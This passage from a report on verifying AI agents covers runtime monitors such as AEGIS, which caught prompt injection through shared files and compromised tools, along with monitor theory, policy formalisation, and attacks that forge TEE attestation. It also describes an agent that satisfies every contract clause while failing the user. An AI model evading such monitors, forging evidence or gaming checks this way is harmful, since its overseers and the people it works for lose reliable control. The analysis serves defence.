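1. Each agent gets a profile of limits that follow from its task. An agent that analyses genetic data for one project might be allowed to read that project's files, run certain tools, contact its model provider and send out a limited amount of data. The system signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
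2. A collector on each machine records six kinds of system call. They cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to the network, sending data and starting programs.
3. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.
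5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four classes of attack on a real machine, with three trials of each. AEGIS detected all of them.

| How the attack reached the agent | Limits it broke | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a shared data file | Files and network | 68 bytes |
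| Instructions in a shared machine's temporary storage | Network | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | Sensitive files and outgoing data | 519 bytes |
| Several hijacked agents working together | Files and data passed between agents | 503 bytes |

The median delay was about 500 milliseconds in every class, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. With a report every tenth of a second, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and with one every ten seconds, it rose to 5 seconds. At the one-second setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The collector added more overhead, slowing file operations by 24% to 28% in tests that did nothing but open or read files, though ordinary work would slow down much less.

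AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, some of which came close to their limits. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if AEGIS wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate actions, it would have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms in 42 actions.

In a separate, simulated test, the limits and the checks across agents caught three of the four attacks (75%). Adding "signatures" also caught the fourth, a compromised tool, which raised the rate to 100%. These signatures are patterns of text known from earlier attacks, not digital signatures. AEGIS leaves this feature off by default, and Li and colleagues note that attackers can disguise their text to avoid known patterns.

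Removing any one of three other checks also let exactly one attack through, and a version that checked only file locations caught none. This match suggests that the researchers designed the checks with these four attacks in mind. The results show that each check contributes to catching these attacks, but they are little evidence of how the checks would handle an attack that nobody anticipated. The comparison with other defences has the same weakness because it used the same four attacks. A strict sandbox caught two of them, and a system that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none.

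### What AEGIS certifies

AEGIS certifies that the actions it observed stayed within declared limits. This comes closer to attesting behaviour than a hash does, but it covers only behaviour that system calls reveal. For the bookkeeping agent, a payment of 900 euros and one of 9,000 would produce almost identical system calls. The collector would record a connection to the bank and the number of bytes sent, but the amount would be encrypted. To enforce the budget, the company would still need a gateway that reads each order.

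A hijacked agent can also do harm without exceeding any limit. For example, an agent allowed to send its model provider a megabyte a day can send it a stolen password. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that an action the profile doesn't rule out doesn't count as a violation.

AEGIS also reacts to violations instead of preventing them. Half a second is fast enough to stop an agent from copying a large dataset, but not always fast enough to protect a short secret. Even the mildest attack leaked 50 bytes, which could hold an international bank account number of at most 34 characters. A payment would have gone out before the verifier received the evidence. The Airlock avoids this delay because it checks each call before making it.

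Finally, the relying party has to trust the collector. AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the cluster's scheduler are trustworthy and that the defender controls them. This is reasonable for a cluster's owner who wants protection from hijacked agents, since the owner runs the collector and is also the relying party. But the bookkeeping company would again face Sokolov's problem of the witness being the suspect, because the service would run the collector and could leave out whatever it didn't want the company to see.

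The service could answer this objection by attesting the collector. A TPM could report that the server had loaded a known kernel and the published collector, and the collector would then report what the agent did. Li and colleagues have not built this, but the design would follow the trusted virtual machine of 2004, in which a hash identifies the checker and the checker attests to the program. The company would still be relying on the identity of a program, though a better one. AEGIS has about 4,300 lines of code, which people can review. The Linux kernel beneath it is far larger, and a flaw there could hide the agent's actions from the collector without changing any measurement.

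## Can the policy be written as a checkable rule?

The payment gateway, the Airlock and AEGIS all compare an agent's actions with limits that somebody wrote in advance. If a company can't express what it wants as such limits, better proofs and hardware won't help. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three test suites for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that formal policy languages cannot express what "sensitive" means in rules such as "do not share sensitive data", because the meaning depends on the context.

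Part of the question has a mathematical answer, which is older than AI agents.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run of a program and can only halt it. A run is the sequence of actions that the program takes. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Let *P* be the set of runs that obey a rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ,

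σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*,

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run and τ is any continuation of them. In words, every run that breaks the rule does so by some particular step, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

The 2,000-euro budget limit is a safety property. If the bookkeeping agent pays out 600, 900 and then 700 euros, the third payment breaks the limit, whatever the agent does next. A monitor that keeps a running total can block that payment.

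Monitors are limited by the information available to them. A monitor can't allow a violation on the chance that a later action will correct it, because the program might stop first. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, and it has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

| Rule | Can a monitor that only halts enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Spend at most 2,000 euros in total | Yes |
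| Send no messages after reading a file | Yes, if it remembers whether the agent has read one |
| Refund every customer eventually | No, because the refund could always come later |
| Refund every customer within 14 days | No, though it can detect a breach |
| Let nobody infer a secret from the agent's messages | No, because this depends on other possible runs |

"Refund every customer eventually" is a liveness property: any unfinished run could still go on to comply, so no finite log can show that the agent has broken the rule. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a log that passes the deadline without a refund shows the breach. Schneider makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property only when the rule sets a maximum wait.

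Even so, halting the agent on day 14 does not issue the refund, and a monitor cannot stop the deadline from passing. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, credits Basin and colleagues with separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A monitor can control a payment but can only observe the passing of a deadline. To guarantee the refund, the monitor must be able to issue it, as the Airlock's control routine does when it returns the escrow.

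### Monitors that can edit a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert their own. They model these monitors as edit automata. A good monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves alone any run that already obeys the rule.

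Suppose the company requires the agent to send the owner a confirmation after every payment. This rule is not a safety property, because a run that breaks it just after a payment complies again once the agent sends the confirmation. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to refuse every payment, since the agent might stop before confirming. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then release both. Ligatti and colleagues call a rule an "infinite renewal" property if an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps returning to compliance. They show that edit automata can enforce any reasonable rule of this kind, including some liveness properties.

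Ray uses almost the same example to show that a gate lacks this power if it must allow, block or replace each tool call before it runs. Once the bank has made the payment, the gate can't undo it. If the gate blocks the payment, it also blocks payments by agents that would have sent the confirmation. Delaying the payment is awkward too, because an agent normally needs the bank's answer before it has anything to confirm. The company could instead forbid any new payment while a confirmation is missing, which is a safety property, or have the gateway write the confirmations itself.

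### Rules about what others can infer

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings. It is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is busy on Monday and free on Tuesday at 10 and at 2. The assistant offers 10 if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and 2 if it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but anyone who knows how the assistant chooses can work out from the offer whether Monday's appointment is an interview.

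The rule that forbids this has to mention two runs, *t* and *t′*:

request(*t*) = request(*t′*) and free(*t*) = free(*t′*) ⇒ offer(*t*) = offer(*t′*).

If the request and the free times are the same, the offer must be the same too. A single run can't break this rule, because the rule compares offers between runs. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of such a rule, however capable it is. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. They also asked nine language models to judge a pair of runs that broke such a rule. The models approved almost every action when they saw each one separately, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

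A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages once the assistant has read why the user is busy, but this also blocks harmless offers. A better solution is to give the program that writes the offers only the free times. The Airlock protects the passport similarly, by never showing its contents to the agent. Comparing runs is less reliable for language models because some of their choices are random, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance, and it takes many runs to show a pattern.

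### Rules about the whole path

Few of the rules people write for agents compare one run with another, but a fair number depend on what the agent did earlier. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects.

| What a check would need to look at | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
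| The contents of files | 38% |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% |

A typical rule in the last group is "run the full test suite before committing". These rules are a minority, but 81% of the projects had at least one.

Checking each action separately is not enough for rules like these. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose certifying an agent's whole planned sequence of actions. In their example, an agent may query a database at most five times, so a sequence of six queries breaks the rule even if each query is permissible on its own. They prove that a system stays within the policy if it runs only certified traces, which are sequences with checkable evidence that they satisfy the policy, and stops when events depart from them. However, they take it as an axiom that the certifier never approves a forbidden sequence, and they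 don't measure how well any real certifier meets this condition.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its actions so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. An email to an outside address might score low on its own but high if the agent has just read a customer database. Ordinary access permissions are the special case that ignores the agent's earlier actions. The framework also covers rules that span several agents, such as a barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

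Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built and tested a monitor for rules of this kind. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*.) People write the rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases, and the monitor applies them as follows:

1. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced.
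2. When the agent requests an action, the monitor finds everything in the graph that leads to it.
3. It evaluates the rules on these events. Datalog's core guarantees an answer in a finite time.
4. It releases the action, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the events that led to it include both an untrusted source and a secret. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email the supplier. The email inherits both the "untrusted" and "secret" labels, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor would allow an email based only on the supplier's document.

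| Test | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that extracted a secret file | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unauthorised requests to a drug database, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when not under attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

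AgentDojo tests how agents handle hidden instructions, and in both columns the agent also received frequent reminders of the user's request. The airline result suggests that giving reasons for refusals helps an agent correct itself. The AgentDojo result shows that rules can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. A stricter rule, which blocked important actions as soon as the agent had read anything untrusted, cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks.

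The zeros largely follow from the design, since a monitor that checks every relevant action will block whatever its rules forbid. They don't show whether the Datalog rules match what a company meant by its written policy.

### Translating ordinary language

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee. The model may leave out a condition, misstate one, or add a rule that isn't in the policy.

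Published error rates are high, but most of them come from translating text other than policies. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96% of language models' translations of planning problems followed the formal language's grammar, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Those figures come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark, so current models probably do better. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the results, but only 57.7% were also faithful to the original. The researchers reviewed the 54 rejected translations from two newer models and classed only 4 as real translation errors, which also suggests improvement.

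A formal language's built-in checks catch few mistakes of meaning. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes using a language model to translate four test rules into code. The researchers accepted three incorrect translations and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. One rule concerned a satellite and the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would calculate a distance of zero between a satellite 400 kilometres up and the ground directly below it. Four rules are too few to estimate an error rate, but the example shows that a wrong rule can run without any warning.

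*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) comes closest to testing a real company policy. Mondl and colleagues automatically translated a policy of 88 rules, written for agents that handle medical records, into the access-rule language Cedar. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied the Cedar rules to recorded runs of non-adversarial tasks, and the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

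Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to their wider coverage of the policy, but overly strict rules could also explain it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't test whether agents could still finish their work, and they relied on another language model to judge whether the rules matched the policy's meaning. The underlying difficulty, according to the survey, is that a new field usually has no independently correct version to compare a translation with.

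One partial remedy is to test the rules before using them. In *Tether* (2026), the user describes a bad state, and a language model looks either for a proof that the policy can never lead there or for a sequence of actions that does. Suppose a translator turned the company's total budget of 2,000 euros into a limit of 2,000 euros per payment. If the owner described the bad state as "more than 2,000 euros spent in total", the search could return three payments of 900 euros. This works only for bad states that the owner thinks of and describes correctly.

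### A trip that satisfies every clause

A contract can also fail even when the translation is perfect. Suppose a family asks an agent for a return flight and three nights in a hotel rated at least 7, for at most 2,000 euros in total. The agent books a flight to Lisbon on 12 May for 700 euros, and three nights in a Porto hotel from 12 June for 900 euros. The hotel is rated 8, and the total is 1,600 euros. The agent can prove every clause and collect its fee, but the family can't use the flight and the hotel together.

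Nobody wrote down that the hotel should be where the flight lands, because people take it for granted. Once somebody notices, it is easy to add:

hotel.city = flight.destination and hotel.first_night = flight.arrival_date.

But the new clauses also forbid some reasonable bookings. The first rules out a hotel in a seaside town an hour from the airport. The second forbids a room for the night of 12 May, which a family needs if they land at one in the morning on 13 May.

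Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract has a similar gap, because it doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. The contract is only an illustration, and adding a city field and one more clause would fix it, but even specialists in formal proof left the requirement out.

Such gaps are less worrying for tasks that many people repeat. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common agreements, so that a clause added after one customer's ruined trip would protect every later customer. A bookkeeping service that pays thousands of similar invoices could build a good set of rules this way, but an agent with an unusual, one-off task would benefit much less.

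### Appointing an expert

Some requirements are hard to write as formulas even when everyone is aware of them, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert" whose verdict "counts as the truth". One such expert is the AI model that rates hotels in the travel contract.

Using an expert makes the clause checkable by changing what it requires. The Airlock can verify that the chosen model gave the Hotel Aurora an 8 based on certain photos and reviews. That proof is valid even if the photos are ten years old. Similarly, the bookkeeping company could replace "pay only genuine invoices" with "pay only invoices that this model approves". A proof of compliance would then show that the model approved each paid invoice, even if some were forged.

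Liu Yanglet and colleagues similarly distinguish a certificate from a confidence score. Their certifier may reject sequences that the policy allows, but must never approve one that the policy forbids. A model that occasionally approves forged invoices fails this test if the policy requires invoices to be genuine, but passes if the policy requires them to be approved by the model.

According to Ray, a fallible judge with given information has a best possible trade-off between blocking good actions and missing bad ones. No combination of rules based on the same information can improve on that trade-off, but better information can. The company would therefore probably gain more by letting the judge see its purchase orders than by adding a second layer of checks on the same invoice. Ray also warns that error rates measured on ordinary cases don't carry over to attackers, who can reword a document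 until the judge accepts it.

An appointed expert can still be useful. Parties to a contract often agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator or surveyor, even though that person can be wrong. The family and the travel agency know in advance who decides, and neither can change the verdict afterwards. That may be enough to settle a 300-euro fee, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether last night's invoice was forged.

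### What would settle the dispute

The existing counts support the view that most policies can become rules, at least for agents with a narrow job. Of the requirements that Hong and colleagues found enforceable, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call. When they enforced these requirements in software, agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Relying on a better model helped less. In one test suite, violations still occurred in 20% of runs with GPT-5, down from 52% with GPT-4o.

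Zheng and colleagues found that only 26.4% of the policies a system could check spelled out the commands and files they referred to. The rest depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 test suites for agent safety and security and found that 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify. Their review shows that researchers often haven't written such rules, but they may still be able to.

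All these figures give each rule equal weight, regardless of how much harm it prevents. The 26% of requirements that Hong and colleagues found unenforceable might include the ones that prevent the most harm.

In a better test, independent teams would each formalise the same written policies from several companies. Researchers would apply each team's rules to the same recorded actions and compare the results with the judgments of the companies' own staff. Frequent disagreement between teams would suggest that the policies are too vague to translate. If the teams agreed with each other but not with the staff, the formal rules would be missing something that people take for granted. The results should include legitimate actions blocked as well as forbidden ones allowed, since the medical-records study shows how little can be concluded from a high block rate alone.

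Researchers could also examine incidents in which agents caused harm and check whether rules written beforehand would have forbidden the actions involved. If the rules would have forbidden them in most cases, companies mainly need to enforce the rules they have. If most incidents resemble the flight to Lisbon and the hotel in Porto, even perfect enforcement would have prevented few of them.

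## Can the hardware's signature be believed?

Even if the company and the bookkeeping service have agreed on a rule that a program can check, such as the 2,000-euro budget, the company still needs to know that the service's server runs that program. Its only evidence may be an attestation report from a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company can believe the report if nobody has stolen the signing key, the hardware signed the true measurement, and the report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers found ways to violate each of these conditions.

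### Stolen keys

A server's memory sits on removable modules outside the processor, so most TEEs encrypt what they store there. Today's server TEEs from Intel and AMD always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An observer who learns that "approved" became "x7f2" at one address can recognize it whenever "x7f2" appears there again. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier TEE for PCs gave stronger protection but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to cover a terabyte.

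Three attacks published in autumn 2025 took advantage of this with an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its socket. Two worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. In WireTap, researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted, SecurityWeek reported. The survey *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works for a company that builds on TEEs, puts the attack's cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain network called Secret, which sent them the secret value from which its encryption keys are derived.

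Battering RAM used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. The device gave the researchers access to memory protected by SGX and broke AMD's attestation on fully patched machines. An attacker needs only brief physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, people who might have such access include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police and anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery.

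The third attack, Chuang and colleagues' TEE.fail, works on servers with the current DDR5 memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching memory traffic cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. The time needed is three minutes according to a news report that the cryptographer Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to the *Physical integrity* survey.

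They used this equipment to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. The key can sign any report, with any measurement, on any computer, so an attacker needs to do the physical attack only once. If the bookkeeping service did this to its own server, it could run its agent with no spending check and still pass every check the company made, by signing reports that contained the promised gateway's measurement.

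The attack also undermines evidence about AI models. When a protected virtual machine uses a protected GPU, the relying party receives a report on each. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. This let them run a chat program for a language model without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

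In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, which describes an attack that makes some writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. In principle, this could roll back a payment gateway's running total, much as restoring an old file could. The researchers used the attack to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. As with TEE.fail, the attacker needs control of the server's software as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

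### What the vendors exclude

Intel replied in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel has also indicated that it cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with an update, so they will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

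This exclusion is reasonable for the customers the vendors had in mind. A bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre wants protection from other tenants and from intruders who break in over the network. It can leave physical security to the cloud provider.

An agent's relying party often doesn't trust the operator of the hardware. The bookkeeping company wants evidence because it doesn't trust the service, but if the service owns the server, its staff can open the case whenever they like. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects. Many of these projects use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, although the hardware's security depends on the operator to protect it physically.

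### False measurements under a genuine key

A dishonest host does not always need to touch the hardware. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the main processor, as a cloud provider does. AMD's design explicitly treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent this attack.

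SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who may change each part of memory. A small security processor fills in this table as the server starts, but malicious firmware can divert its writes away from the table. Setup then appears to succeed, but the host can still change protected data. The host can then start an altered virtual machine and replace its stored measurement with that of the approved one. The security processor signs the false measurement with its genuine key. This forgery worked every time in the researchers' tests, which they ran on their own server and not on a commercial cloud.

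AMD could fix this flaw with firmware updates. Schlüter and colleagues reported it in August 2025. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company released updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the details on 14 April 2026. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix, but in this case the providers are also the possible attackers.

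The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more software attacks in November. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way for a malicious host to interfere with the same set-up and forge valid reports for AMD machines. *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

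Even a true report, signed with a key that nobody has stolen, can mislead the company if the report describes a different machine from the one the company is connected to. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. In one common version, the TEE's report contains a temporary public key that the server created for the connection, and the company checks that the server holds the matching private key.

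This check proves nothing if the temporary private key leaks. An attacker who has it can pass on the genuine report, complete the connection from another machine, and receive whatever the company sends. The report contains the temporary key but nothing that ties it to this connection. Sardar (2026) notes that the key might leak through a bug, or because someone other than the agent supplied it.

The vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697. The entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, covers several versions of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs, on both AMD and Intel hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the problem also affects other systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. It adds that the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection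 and that none prevented relaying.

There are at least two proposed remedies. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that attests that the server's contribution to the connection's key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. Existing programs need no changes. Another approach sends the report after the connection is set up, so that the report can refer to that connection.

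The bookkeeping company could also avoid relying on the connection for its most important evidence. If the gateway signs each payment order with a key that never leaves the TEE, someone who diverts the connection may read the company's invoices but cannot change a signed order.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | The machine itself | Under $1,000 | Out of scope (Intel) |
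| Battering RAM | The machine, briefly | Under 50 euros | Out of scope (Intel) |
| TEE.fail | The machine and its operating system | Under $1,000 | Out of scope (Intel and AMD) |
| Fabricked | The host's firmware and hypervisor | None | Firmware updates (AMD) |
| Relay flaw | The connection's temporary key | None | Security advisory (Cocos AI) |

Severity scores are a poor guide to these risks. An IETF draft (2026) on the relay flaw lists scores of 7.5 out of 10 for that flaw and 5.9 for Fabricked. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score because nobody has given them a catalogue number. A company that relied only on scores would overlook those two, which are the attacks a dishonest server owner could most easily use.

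### Patches and revocation

Defenders of TEEs can point out that vendors repair flaws within their threat models, and that a relying party can check whether a machine has the repair. For example, an AMD EPYC 7003 processor reports a firmware version of at least 29 after the Fabricked update, so a verifier can refuse any earlier version.

An operator might try to report version 29 while running version 28. AMD's design prevents this by giving each version its own key material. In simplified form, every chip has a secret root seed, *k*₂₅₅, and derives the others from it in turn:

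*k*ᵢ₋₁ = hash(*k*ᵢ).

Version 28 receives *k*₂₈. An attacker who breaks that version can compute *k*₂₇ and all earlier keys, but not *k*₂₉, because reversing the hash is infeasible. Updating to version 29 therefore restores trust in the chip, as long as the root seed stays secret.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that root seed from an EPYC 7003 processor using only software. Anyone who has a chip's root seed can compute its key for every firmware version and forge a report from firmware the chip is not running. Their proposed remedies would mostly change the hardware or the boot code that AMD makes permanent at manufacture. Until there is a convincing repair, a cautious relying party that distrusts whoever controls the server should probably not accept reports from this generation of chips.

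AMD has also shipped fixes for some attacks that it considers out of scope. Shen reported one such attack, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) classified as physical and therefore excluded, but AMD provided updates anyway.

The vendor can revoke a stolen key only once it learns of the theft, which may never happen because forged reports look exactly like genuine ones. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, that the theft could happen months or years before a company installs the processor, for instance if it buys the chip second-hand. A buyer can reset some Intel machines to give them a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one.

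### Who holds the machine

A more practical reply is to have a third party hold the machine. If the bookkeeping service rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider, its staff cannot reach the memory modules or replace the server's firmware without an accomplice at the provider. According to the *Physical integrity* survey, an interposer attack in a guarded data centre would be hard to keep secret because a chain of people would know about it.

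The company then has to trust the cloud provider, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. That trust may still be reasonable, because a large provider has little to gain from hiding a bookkeeping service's overspending. It is less reasonable if the threat comes from a government that can order the provider to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone.

An ordinary attestation report does not show where the machine is. When the survey appeared, its author could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get an Intel report that looked like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations identified the provider, and Google was reportedly working on a way to do the same. The Proof-of-Guardrail prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon vouched for both the software and the location.

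*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a general solution. Every processor has a unique identifier, and the owner of a data centre signs a certificate for each one it holds. The verifier checks the usual report and then looks for the processor's identifier among these certificates. An attacker with a compromised server at home cannot pass, because the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's processor. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. The owner can also withdraw a certificate at once, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

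Intel now offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines whose location its members have verified. The survey found that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already required more than a valid TEE report from an unknown machine or began to do so.

These schemes exclude the bookkeeping service's own server, but they don't protect against a dishonest cloud provider, which could use an attack like Fabricked and still have a valid certificate for its data centre's location. The company would still depend on patches and on the provider's honesty.

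Using several machines can reduce this dependence. The company could ask its bank to require signatures from two gateways, one on Intel hardware at one provider and one on AMD hardware at another. A payment that broke the budget would then need two separate breaches. The providers need to differ as well as the brands, since one person with both servers could attack each of them. This arrangement reduces privacy, because both gateways see every payment and breaking into either one would reveal them.

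Most attackers lack the access these attacks require. A thief who sends a forged invoice or breaks into the service's office network normally can't open its server or change the firmware, so a TEE still protects the spending check from them. The TEE's signature is much weaker evidence when the possible attacker is the server's owner, who has that access.

### Proofs that need no hardware key

Formal proofs and succinct proofs avoid this problem. The company can check them on its own computer, and the service gains nothing by taking its server apart, because the server holds no secret that would let the service prove a false statement.

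A formal proof depends on a correct checker and an accurate description of the tools, and Lean's kernel accepted false proofs in 2026. A succinct proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and on code that matches the published protocol. Flaws in proof checking are in one respect more dangerous than TEE.fail, because anyone who can send a file can exploit a checker bug without physical access to a server.

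However, such a bug is easier to recover from than a key theft. Once the developers have fixed the checker, the company can rerun it on every stored formal proof and find the false ones. After a key theft, rechecking attestation reports won't reveal the forged ones, because their signatures are valid too. The company has to doubt every report signed with that key since the theft, and it may not know when the theft happened.

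Somebody also has to refuse payments that come without a proof, and hardware is often expected to ensure this. If the service runs the gateway that refuses them, the company needs evidence that the gateway is really running, so it must again rely on the hardware's signature. If the bank checks each proof before it pays, the company no longer needs that signature for the budget. The bank can also supply the running total, because it already has a record of what has left the account.

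## Does the evidence cover every action and match the world?

Even if the bank checks a genuine proof against its own running total, the proof is about a description of payments, which may be incomplete. Ciliberto and colleagues give three conditions that connect a contract's records with the world. Let *s* be the recorded state and *w* the state of the world.

- Coverage: the model of each tool includes everything the tool can do. If a call can take the records from *s* to *s′*, the model allows *s′*.
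- Fidelity: the records keep matching reality. If *s* correctly describes *w* when a call starts, and the call leads to records *s′* and a world *w′*, then *s′* correctly describes *w′*.
- Adequacy: compliance is enough for safety. If *s* correctly describes *w* and satisfies the clauses, then *w* is safe.

The proof an agent sends with each call establishes none of these. Somebody has to establish them separately, and if any of them is false, an action with a valid proof can still cause harm.

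### One booking, three failures

Suppose the agent under the travel contract has committed 1,100 of the family's 2,000 euros and asks to book the third night for 900. The total would be exactly 2,000 euros, so the agent can prove that the booking complies, and the Airlock books the night.

Coverage fails if the card provider adds and reports a 15-euro currency fee that the tool's model leaves out. The model allows recorded spending only to stay at 1,100 euros or rise to 2,000, so a record of 2,015 euros breaks the contract. If the provider never reports the fee, the records show 2,000 euros and the clause still seems to hold, but fidelity fails.

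Now suppose there is no fee, but the hotel cancels the room a day after confirming it and the records don't change. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove that it has reached the goal and collect its 300 euros, although the family has nowhere to sleep on the third night. If the entry in the records means "the hotel is holding a room", it has become false, so fidelity has failed. If it means only "the hotel sent a confirmation", it is still true, but a confirmation was not enough to justify the payment, so adequacy has failed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording an expiry time with each confirmation. The agent must prove the goal before that time, and the method works only if the hotel keeps its promise to hold the room until then.

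Finally, suppose the hotel keeps the room and charges exactly 900 euros, but the charge arrives the day before the family's rent is due, so the rent payment bounces. Every clause holds and every record is accurate, but the contract was not adequate because it did not cover the rent.

### Keeping the ledger true

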